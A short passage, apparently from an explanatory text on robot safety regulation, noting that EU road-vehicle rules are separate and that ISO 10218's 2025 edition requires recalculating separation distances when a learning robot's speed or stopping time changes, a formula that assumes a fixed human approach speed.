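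Neither law directly governs the merging car, because the EU regulates road vehicles separately.

Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, engineers must recalculate the separation distance if learning changes the robot's speed or stopping time. The standard's formula uses the assumed human approach speed discussed earlier, so it cannot show when a worker has started to exceed that speed.
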